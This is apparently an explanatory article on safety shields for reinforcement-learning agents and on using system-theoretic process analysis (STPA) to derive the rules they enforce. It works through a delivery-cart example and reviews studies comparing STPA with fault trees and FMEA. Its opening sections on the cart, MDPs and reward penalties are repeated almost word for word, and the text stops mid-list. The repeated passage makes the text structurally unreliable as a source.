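# Building safety shields for reinforcement learning agents with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA)

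## Reinforcement learning agents and the purpose of a shield

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers now apply the method to robots, cars and factories. A safety shield is a separate component that checks each action the agent is about to take, and blocks or replaces the action if it would break a stated safety rule. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from systems engineering, is one way to find such rules. The analyst starts from the losses that people want to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them.

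### The cart and the learning loop

In an invented example, a delivery cart drives down a corridor towards a person who is standing still. The cart's speed is 0, 1 or 2 metres per second. Once a second, the agent chooses to brake (speed down by 1), hold, or accelerate (speed up by 1), but the speed always stays between 0 and 2. The cart then moves for one second at the new speed. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss, such as an injury, under some worst-case conditions. Here, the hazard is a gap of less than 1 m between the cart and the person.

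Suppose the gap is 4 m and the cart is moving at 2 m/s. If the agent holds, the cart covers 2 m and the gap shrinks to 2 m. If the agent then brakes, the cart slows to 1 m/s and rolls one more metre, and a second brake command stops it with a gap of 1 m, which is just acceptable. If the agent holds again instead, the cart covers another 2 m and reaches the person.

The standard mathematical model of such a situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. For the cart, a state is a pair $(g, v)$ of gap and speed, and the actions are the three commands. The cart's transitions are certain, so holding in state $(4, 2)$ leads to $(2, 2)$ with probability 1. On a wet floor, the same command might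 lead to any of several states, with different probabilities. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the cart got there.

At each step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$; the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write as

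$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value. The agent is not given the transition function, so it has to try actions, including some that turn out badly, and observe the results.

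### Why a high expected reward leaves room for rare dangerous actions

Maximising expected return can be unsafe because the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, so frequent small gains can outweigh a rare hazard. Suppose the cart can save 10 seconds on a delivery by keeping up its speed past a blind doorway, but on one run in a thousand somebody is standing just beyond it, too close for the cart to stop in time. The designer awards one point per second saved and takes off 1,000 points for a gap under 1 m. Leaving discounting aside, speeding past the doorway gains 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 9 points on average. An agent that has correctly learned to maximise expected return will therefore do it on every run, and about one run in a thousand will end in the hazard.

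A penalty above 10,000 points would reverse the choice, but only if the agent experiences the event during training. The chance that 500 training runs contain nobody behind the doorway is 0.999 to the power 500, or about 61%. In that case the penalty does not affect the policy, whatever its size. If somebody does stand there during training on a real cart, the agent learns about the danger by hitting that person.

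Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same two points in general terms: an agent that is still exploring may pick harmful actions because it lacks information, and an agent that uses the best of what it has learned is still not guaranteed to avoid them. In one of their demonstrations, a simulated drone has to deliver a package across a grid of cells without hitting a building, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. Although the reward included a penalty for collisions, the policy the agent learned without a shield took the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings, with a relatively high risk of a crash.

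Pranger and Könighofer found something similar on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 for sliding into the lava, and had a fixed 0.1 probability of slipping on the slippery tiles. Over five training runs, the average reward settled at a reasonable level, but the agent kept falling into the lava. These experiments used toy worlds, and the lava test tried only one penalty size, so they don't rule out that some penalty would have worked. They do show that an agent can keep having accidents while earning a respectable reward, so the reward curve alone would not have revealed the problem.

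### A penalty, a cost limit or a shield

Könighofer and colleagues group the responses to this problem into three kinds: engineering the reward, adding a separate cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime. The three differ a good deal in the safety they guarantee.

Adding a penalty to the reward gives the weakest assurance of safety. The designer multiplies the safety cost by a penalty coefficient, subtracts the result from the reward, and trains the agent as usual, so the agent can trade safety against speed. The coefficient is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but was supposed to stay inside a smaller safe region. The robot incurred very high safety costs with a coefficient of 1, while a coefficient of 5 kept those costs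 down but prevented it from learning to earn any reward.

Sometimes no penalty coefficient works. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example in *Position*, a paper arguing against fixed penalties for hard requirements. The goal is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The right answer lies inside the interval, at $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. Replacing the requirement with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. This curve bends downwards over the whole interval, so its lowest point is always at one end, and no choice of $c$ gives the right answer. For $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which violates the requirement. For $c$ above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the requirement by more than necessary and gives the worst possible value of $\cos x$. At $c = 1$ the two ends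 tie.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a correct penalty coefficient exists for convex problems, although one still has to find it. Their more worrying point is about accountability, and I think it is the decisive one for safety work.

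## Reinforcement learning agents and the purpose of a shield

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers used this method to train the Go program AlphaGo and now apply it to robots, cars and factories. A safety shield is a separate component that checks each action the agent is about to take, and blocks or replaces the action if it would break a stated safety rule. One way to find these rules is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from systems engineering. The analyst starts from the losses that people want to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them.

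### The cart and the learning loop

In an invented example, a delivery cart drives down a corridor towards a person who is standing still. The cart's speed is 0, 1 or 2 metres per second. Once a second, the agent chooses to brake (speed down by 1), hold, or accelerate (speed up by 1), and the cart moves at the new speed for one second. Braking at 0 or accelerating at 2 leaves the speed unchanged. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss, such as an injury, under some worst-case conditions. Here, the hazard is a gap of less than 1 m between the cart and the person.

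Suppose the gap is 4 m and the cart is moving at 2 m/s. If the agent holds, the cart covers 2 m, leaving a gap of 2 m. If the agent then brakes, the cart slows to 1 m/s and rolls another 1 m, and a second brake command stops it with a gap of 1 m, the smallest acceptable gap. If the agent holds a second time instead, the cart covers another 2 m and reaches the person.

The standard mathematical model of such a situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its possible states form a set $S$, and the actions open to the agent form a set $A$. The function $R(s, a)$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that this action leads to state $s'$. For the cart, a state is a pair $(g, v)$ of gap and speed, and the actions are the three commands. The cart's transitions are certain. For example, holding in state $(4,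 2)$ leads to $(2, 2)$ with probability 1. On a wet floor, the same command might lead to any of several states with different probabilities. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the cart got there.

At each step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$; the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write as

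$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The agent does not know the transition function at first, so it has to try actions and see what follows, including actions that turn out badly.

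### Why a high expected reward leaves room for rare dangerous actions

Maximising the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ can be unsafe because it is an average, in which frequent small gains can outweigh a rare hazard. Suppose the cart can save 10 seconds on a delivery by keeping up its speed past a blind doorway, and that on one run in a thousand somebody is standing just beyond it, too close for the cart to stop in time. The designer awards one point per second saved and deducts 1,000 points for a gap under 1 m. Ignoring discounting, keeping up speed gains 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 9 points on average. An agent that maximises expected return will therefore do it on every run, and about one run in a thousand will end in the hazard even though the agent has correctly solved the problem the designer set.

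A penalty above 10,000 points would reverse the choice, but only if the event occurs during training. The chance that 500 training runs contain nobody behind the doorway is 0.999 to the power 500, or about 61%. In that case the penalty has no effect on the policy, whatever its size. If somebody does stand there while a real cart is training, the agent learns about the danger by hitting that person.

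*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent that is still exploring may pick harmful actions because it lacks information, and that an agent using the best of what it has learned is still not guaranteed to avoid them. In one demonstration, a simulated drone has to deliver a package across a grid of cells without hitting a building, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. Even though the reward included a penalty for collisions, the agent trained without a shield learned the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of a crash.

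Pranger and Könighofer found something similar on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for sliding into the lava, and the slippery tiles pushed it sideways with probability 0.1. The average reward over five training runs settled at a reasonable level, but the agent kept falling in. These are toy worlds, and the lava test used only one penalty size, so the results don't rule out that another penalty would have worked. They do show that an agent can keep having accidents while earning a reasonable reward, so someone who looks only at the reward curve can miss them.

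### A penalty, a cost limit or a shield

Könighofer and colleagues group the responses to this problem into three kinds: engineering the reward, adding a separate cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime. The guarantees these approaches offer differ considerably.

Adding a penalty to the reward gives the weakest assurance of safety. The designer multiplies the safety cost by a penalty coefficient and subtracts the result from the reward, so the agent can still trade safety for speed. The coefficient is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a smaller safe region. With a coefficient of 1, the robot incurred very high safety costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept them low but never learned to earn any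 reward.

Sometimes no penalty coefficient works. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper against fixed penalties for hard requirements, gives a small example. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The right answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. Replacing the requirement with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. This curve is concave over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at one end. For $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which violates the requirement. For $c$ above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the requirement but gives the largest possible value of $\cos x$. At $c = 1$ the two ends tie, so no value of $c$ gives the right answer.

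Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and that for convex problems a correct coefficient exists, if one can find it. Their more worrying point for safety work is that penalties reduce accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient weakens a requirement just as relaxing a stated limit does, but it passes for routine tuning, whereas everyone can see when a limit has been relaxed.

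A cost limit keeps safety out of the reward. In a constrained MDP, each action carries a cost as well as a reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$ among those whose expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ is at most a limit $d$. The Lagrangian approach, a common method, amounts to a penalty whose coefficient changes during training. The coefficient rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

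This guarantee is definite, but it applies only to an average. If each run in which the cart enters the hazard has a cost of 1, speeding past the doorway every time has an expected cost of 0.001 per run, so a limit of 0.001 permits it. Under a limit of 0.0005, the best policy speeds past the doorway with probability 0.5 on each run. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a similar tiny MDP, in which the best policy within the limit takes a costly action half the time. It criticizes classic shields because they would block the action outright and so miss this solution. Whether that is a fault surely depends on what the cost represents. Choosing at random is sensible if the cost is battery wear, but few people would want it if the cost is an injury.

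If costs are never negative, a policy that meets an average cost limit of zero practically never incurs one, but the agent can still violate the limit during training. The algorithm of Achiam and colleagues bounds how far each update can overshoot the limit, but that bound is generally above zero. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, point out that the commonly used methods typically reach the limit only in the long run, after a possibly unbounded number of violations. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven ways of writing a constraint, and the most demanding require the cost to stay under a threshold with probability 1 at every step. That is probably what most people have in mind for a cart and a person, but some mechanism still has to enforce it while the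 agent is learning.

A shield acts on individual actions. Say the gap is 2 m, the speed is 2 m/s, and the agent chooses to hold. The shield checks the command against the rule and a model of how the cart moves, then sends a brake command instead, regardless of how many points the agent would have earned. Some shields instead offer the agent only safe actions to choose from. Both kinds have to look ahead, because an action that is harmless now can leave no room to stop later.

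If the model is correct and the cart starts from a state where a safe action exists, the shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards. Where randomness makes this guarantee impossible, a shield can instead block actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. On the lava grid, Pranger and Könighofer set thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and the agents had only a small number of accidents and reached a high reward early. In another drone test from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with a second drone in the same airspace, the shielded agent never collided and learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward.

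The shield depends on the model and cannot protect against a danger if the model omits information needed to detect it. Engineers also may not know the transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that estimates them from sampled transitions, but the resulting guarantee holds with high confidence rather than with certainty.

### Runtime assurance

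A shield is one form of what aerospace engineers call runtime assurance, which means monitoring a controller in operation and overriding it when safety requires. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the controller was human. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

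In their notation, the mechanism takes the state $x$ and the main controller's desired command, $u_{\text{des}}$, and returns the command the aircraft carries out, $u_{\text{act}}$. The returned command must keep the system safe and should otherwise stay as close as possible to $u_{\text{des}}$. The mechanism does not depend on how the main controller works inside, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety proof, a large practical advantage when the controller is a neural network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods.

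### Where the rule comes from

Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?"). A shield can provide very good verification for one particular rule, but it does not address validation.

Early work on shields for reinforcement learning took the safety rules as given. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a 100-litre hot water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the inflow valve opens or closes, it must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The method turns these requirements into a shield, but someone has to decide that three seconds is long enough. If the valve needed five, the shield would still enforce three, and every proof about the shield would still hold.

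The same doubt applies to the cart's rule. A gap of 1 m may be enough for a person who stands still, but perhaps not for one who steps forward. Maybe the rule should mention speed as well as distance. Hard braking could itself be dangerous if the load can slide off. The shield cannot find these problems through computation, and it will not stop an accident that no rule covers.

STPA offers a procedure for finding the rules a shield should enforce. Senczyszyn (2026) adapts it to reinforcement learning in *RL-STPA*, arguing that existing evaluation methods fail to identify hazards systematically. It is much less clear how far any procedure can go towards showing that no rule is missing.

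## From losses to unsafe control actions: how STPA works

STPA grew out of STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts, and fragments injure somebody. Engineers prevent the accident by breaking the chain, say with thicker metal or a barrier around the tank. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argued that traditional models of causation are inadequate for modern systems that mix software, people and organisations. STAMP is a broader model that attributes accidents to inadequate control, which can occur when a part breaks but also when every part works.

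Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. They also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor, so it picked up a false signal and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had failed.

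Similarly, the cart that speeds past a blind doorway has a working motor, brakes and sensors, so an engineer who looked only for broken parts would find nothing wrong.

STAMP therefore treats safety as keeping a system within constraints, much as air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. STPA is a procedure for working out, before an accident, how that control could break down. The analyst lists losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and then looks for scenarios that could cause them.

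### Losses, hazards and system-level constraints

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders consider unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas suggest asking stakeholders what they value and turning each answer into a loss, so the list can include a missed delivery or a damaged reputation as well as an injury. The description of a loss should not mention a component or a cause, such as "brake failure".

The cart's analysis has a single loss, L-1: a person suffers an injury. The choice of losses affects which control actions count as unsafe. With only L-1 listed, a cart that never leaves its dock avoids every loss. If the hospital or warehouse that owns the cart also listed missed deliveries, braking for no reason in an empty corridor would count as an unsafe control action too.

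Next come the hazards, for which Leveson and Thomas set three tests:

- A hazard describes a state of the whole system. "The brakes fail" is a cause of a hazard, and "the floor is wet" is a state of the environment, which the designers do not control.
- Some worst-case environment exists in which the hazard leads to a loss. It need not do so every time.
- The designers never want the system to be in that state. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flying is what it is for.

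They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard should define what unsafe means. At this stage, they advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

The cart's hazard is H-1: the gap between the cart and a person is less than 1 m [L-1]. The loss it can lead to is in brackets. H-1 describes the whole system, and it leads to an injury if, say, the person steps forward at the wrong moment. It meets the third test because the example assumes that a machine unloads the cart. If people took parcels off by hand, the cart would have to come within 1 m of them, and H-1 would need to specify a moving cart.

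Inverting a hazard gives a system-level constraint. For H-1, this is SC-1, which requires the cart to keep a gap of at least 1 m from people. A second kind of constraint covers what the system must do if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, SC-2 requires the cart to detect a gap below 1 m and limit the harm. Neither constraint names a device, because requiring a laser scanner, for instance, would rule out other solutions before anybody had considered them.

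### The control structure

The analyst then draws the system as a set of control loops, with controllers at the top and the processes they control underneath. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Each controller has a control algorithm, which determines its commands, and a process model, which is its internal representation of the process it controls. A pilot's process model is a mental picture of the aircraft, while a thermostat's might be a single temperature.

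In the cart's control structure, a human dispatcher sends destinations to the agent, and the agent sends brake, hold and accelerate commands to the motor and brakes. The agent receives the gap from a range sensor and the speed from a wheel sensor, and it reports the cart's position to the dispatcher.

Leveson and Thomas use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. In their main example, an aircraft's brake control unit has to pulse the brakes during a skid. Its process model must therefore include whether the aircraft is skidding, so the unit needs feedback about wheel speed. The cart's agent has to stop in time, so it needs feedback about the gap and the cart's speed. If people in the corridor can walk towards the cart, their speed also matters, and neither sensor reports it directly. Drawing the diagram can reveal a missing signal like this before the analyst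 considers any commands.

An arrow in the diagram means only that a controller can send a command. In the last step, the analyst considers whether the process carries out that command.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The definition includes context because engineers would leave a command out of the design if it were unsafe in every context. For example, an aircraft has to brake after landing, but braking during takeoff can cause an accident.

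A well-stated unsafe control action has five parts. In "the automatic brake controller provides the brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3]", the source is the automatic brake controller, the type is "provides", the control action is the brake command, and the context is a normal takeoff. The fifth part is the bracketed link to a hazard, in this case slowing down when it is too late to abandon the takeoff.

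The context in an unsafe control action should be the actual state of the world, but people often get it wrong. "Provides the brake command, resulting in a collision" gives the outcome and omits the circumstances. "Provides the brake command when it wrongly registers a landing" gives a cause, which belongs in the last step. A shield has to decide at runtime whether a command is unsafe, and it can only do so if the rule specifies the circumstances to check.

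A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller provides it, and this leads to a hazard.
2. The controller does not provide it, and this leads to a hazard.
3. The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

The last way applies only to actions that have a duration. Each of the cart's brake commands covers a single second, so the table below treats a run of brake commands as one continuous action. The table gives one unsafe control action (UCA) of each kind, with the controller constraint (C) obtained by inverting it.

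| Kind | Unsafe control action | Controller constraint | Hazard and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | UCA-1: The agent accelerates when the speed is 1 m/s and the gap is less than 4 m. | C-1: The agent must not accelerate when the speed is 1 m/s and the gap is less than 4 m. | H-1, L-1 |
| Not provided | UCA-2: The agent does not brake when the speed is 2 m/s and the gap is less than 4 m. | C-2: The agent must brake when the speed is 2 m/s and the gap is less than 4 m. | H-1, L-1 |
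| Too late | UCA-3: The agent starts to brake from 2 m/s after the gap has fallen below 2 m. | C-3: The agent must start to brake from 2 m/s before the gap falls below 2 m. | H-1, L-1 |
| Stopped too soon | UCA-4: The agent stops braking when the speed is still 1 m/s and the gap is less than 2 m. | C-4: The agent must keep braking until the cart stands still when the gap is less than 2 m. | H-1, L-1 |

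The numbers follow from how the cart moves. If the agent accelerates from 1 m/s or fails to brake at 2 m/s when the gap is 3 m, the cart covers 2 m in the next second and leaves a gap of 1 m. It is then moving at 2 m/s, so it rolls another metre and reaches the person even if the agent brakes immediately. With a gap of 4 m, either mistake leaves 2 m, just enough to stop with 1 m to spare. For UCA-3, a gap of 1.5 m at 2 m/s shrinks to 0.5 m even if the agent brakes immediately. For UCA-4, the agent brakes once from 2 m/s with a gap of 2 m, so the cart is moving at 1 m/s with 1 m left. If the agent then holds, the cart rolls the last metre.

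The constraints refer to both speed and distance, although the hazard refers only to distance. This resolves one of the doubts about the cart's original rule.

STPA can show that a rule needs a time limit or a distance, but somebody has to calculate or measure the value, as with the three seconds for the water tank valve. Leveson and Thomas leave the value blank in many of their constraints, as in "within TBD seconds after touchdown", where TBD means "to be determined".

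Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds as provably complete. That seems right, but the claim covers kinds of command, not contexts. Suppose the cart is standing still 1.5 m from the person and the agent accelerates, moving the cart 1 m and shrinking the gap to 0.5 m. None of the four constraints in the table forbids this, even though the table has an entry of every kind. A full analysis would go through all three commands at every speed. A computer can check every case for a system as small as the cart, but an analyst of a real hospital or aircraft has to come up with the contexts.

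The search can also expose a missing hazard. An analyst who asks when braking might be unsafe may notice that braking at 2 m/s throws an unsecured load off the cart. This does not trace back to H-1. Leveson and Thomas advise adding or revising a hazard in such a case, so the analyst adds H-2: the load leaves the cart. With a person 3 m ahead and a loose load on board, C-2 requires braking and the new constraint forbids it. No shield can satisfy both, so somebody has to strap the load down or lower the cart's top speed.

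Analysts should list unsafe control actions even where a safeguard already exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails. For the cart, this means analysing the agent as if it had no shield. The constraints are still ordinary sentences at this point, but a shield needs them in a logical notation that a machine can check.

### Loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how the hazard could occur. One group covers why a controller might give an unsafe command. Leveson and Thomas name four general reasons: the controller itself fails, its control algorithm is inadequate, another controller sends it an unsafe input, or its process model is wrong.

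The agent at the blind doorway has an inadequate control algorithm because training has taught it to keep up its speed. A well-trained agent can cause the same collision if its process model is wrong. Suppose the range sensor's readings arrive one second late, and the cart is moving at 2 m/s with a true gap of 2 m. The sensor still reads 4 m, a distance at which holding speed would be acceptable, so the agent holds speed and the cart hits the person. A shield that relied on the same reading would let the command through.

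In the aircraft brake example, the wheel speed sensor can correctly read zero for a moment during anti-skid braking while the aircraft is still moving fast. If the brake controller wrongly treats that reading as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, it releases the brakes in the middle of the landing.

Other scenarios begin with a correct command that the system fails to carry out. The agent brakes at a gap of 2 m, but the wheels slide on a wet floor and the cart covers the full 2 m. The agent has obeyed every constraint in the table, so a shield that checks its commands against them would block nothing. Better tyres might help, and so might a lower speed limit on wet floors, with a sensor to detect them.

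Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing this step to a list of single causes such as "sensor failure", because such a list doesn't show how factors combine. They also link every scenario to an unsafe control action or a hazard, and through it to a loss. If a new cart takes longer to stop, the engineers can follow these links to find which constraints need new values.

The analysis grows quickly for a real system. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, studied a cancer treatment in which staff draw up a new radiation plan during the session. They identified 119 control actions and 496 unsafe control actions. Most of the unsafe control actions came from the way staff and software interact, and relatively few from system failures. The team met monthly for a year, and each member spent several more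 hours working between meetings. They considered countermeasures for only 239 of the 496, leaving out those that existing checks would catch.

### Comparison with fault trees and failure mode analysis

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) as the two most common older methods. Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from one unwanted event, such as the cart hitting a person, and works down through AND and OR gates to basic events, such as a dead sensor. The aim is to find the smallest combinations of basic events that would cause the accident. In FMEA, the analyst starts from the parts, lists how each could fail and what would follow, and scores each failure for severity, likelihood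 and difficulty of detection. The analyst then multiplies the three scores to decide which failures to fix first.

Both methods suit hardware with known failure rates. An analyst can add "the agent holds when it should brake" to a fault tree, but the method does little to prompt the idea, and the event has no obvious failure rate.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the comparisons they refer to, STPA found every cause that the traditional methods found, along with many others, and that it took much less time and cost much less money. The published evidence supports only part of this claim.

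Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. On average, STPA accounted for 44% of the software safety requirements the students wrote, FMEA for 33% and fault trees for 23%. STPA was also the slowest, at 116 minutes compared with 94 and 88 for the other two. The percentages are shares of what the students wrote, not of a complete list of requirements, so a method that leads people to write more will score well. Only three groups used each method, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. They had two hours of training per method, while the full course described in Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) takes about 40.

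Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car's automatic braking for obstacles ahead, a system much closer to the cart. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22. By their count, both methods found 13 of the same hazards, FMEA alone found 8, and STPA alone found 9. Their item-by-item list leaves 11 STPA hazards without a match, because two broad STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries. They concluded that the methods give similar results and estimated that both took about the same time.

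Several of the hazards that only STPA found involve the car braking unnecessarily, which an analyst would expect to find by asking when *providing* a command is unsafe. Only the FMEA included a failed switch between automatic and manual braking, and an attacker posing as a measuring device. One author carried out the STPA and another the FMEA, so some of the differences may reflect the people rather than the methods. Even so, the eight hazards that only the FMEA found are hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. Sulaman and colleagues also point out that earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA came from people who had created STPA or helped to develop it.

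Comparing methods by raw counts can mislead. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2016 comparison by Pawlicki and colleagues in which FMEA found 132 failure modes, while STPA found 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios. Failure modes and causal scenarios are different things, so the larger number does not show that STPA was more thorough. Of the 62 radiotherapy studies in the review, 75% used FMEA and 10% used STPA.

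A test against a benchmark is more informative. McCormack, Read and Hulme compared STPA with three other systems-based methods this way in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But a single analyst applied each method, so the result could be due as much to the analyst as to STPA.

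STPA does not produce probabilities, and a common objection is that it depends on judgement in this way. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. Precise figures can also be wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. This is a fair answer to people who want probabilities, but it does not help an analyst who never thinks of the blind doorway.

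## Analysing a controller whose decisions were learned

To explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, an STPA analyst looks at how the controller decides. An engineer can read the aircraft brake controller's software and find the rule that misinterprets zero wheel speed. But if the cart's agent is a neural network, as many modern agents are, its policy consists of thousands or millions of numbers, which training has adjusted until the resulting commands earn a high reward. Some of those numbers may together act like a rule about doorways or an estimate of the person's distance, but nobody wrote such a rule, and an engineer can't look it up.

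Most of the analysis stays the same when the controller's decisions were learned. Accelerating at 1 m/s with a gap of less than 4 m leads to the hazard whether the command comes from a neural network, a hand-written program or a person with a joystick. An analyst can therefore get as far as the controller constraints, which are what a shield needs, without examining the network's internals.

A learned controller first becomes difficult to analyse when identifying loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts these scenarios into four classes according to where the control loop goes wrong. The following examples apply the classes to the cart accelerating at 1 m/s with a true gap of 3 m.

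| Class | What goes wrong | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller has correct information and still gives the unsafe command. | The sensor reads 3 m and the agent accelerates. |
| 2 | The information is wrong, late or missing. | The sensor reads 6 m and the agent accelerates. |
| 3 | The controller does not give the unsafe command, but the process receives it. | The agent holds, but a delayed accelerate command reaches the motor. |
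| 4 | The process does not receive the unsafe command, but behaves as if it had. | The agent holds, but the cart speeds up on a ramp. |

Delayed commands and ramps lie outside the network, so engineers can study them as they would for any other machine. They can study a faulty sensor too, but they can't tell by inspecting the network which wrong readings would make it accelerate.

The hardest case is when the agent accelerates despite a correct reading. Thomas suggests asking experts why the controller would decide that way, which took less than 15 minutes on one real project. A more rigorous option is to examine the controller's parts, such as its responsibilities, process model and decision rule. For a neural network, there may be no expert who knows the answer, and the network isn't divided into those parts.

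### RL-STPA: testing the agent in place of reading it

Senczyszyn's RL-STPA, published in April 2026, uses experiments to look for the causes. The test case is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 m/s and deliver the package within 0.5 m of the target. One of the hazards is flying closer than 0.25 m to an obstacle.

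A conventional drone might have separate modules for navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, which an analyst could draw as separate controllers, but here one network does everything. Senczyszyn therefore splits the mission by time into three phases: takeoff and point-to-point flight, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The agent still trains on the whole mission, for 20 million steps, so that it can learn strategies that span the phases. The analyst then tests each phase separately. In the avoidance test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a target on the other side.

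For this phase, the analysis lists four unsafe control actions:

- The agent does not avoid an obstacle it is approaching.
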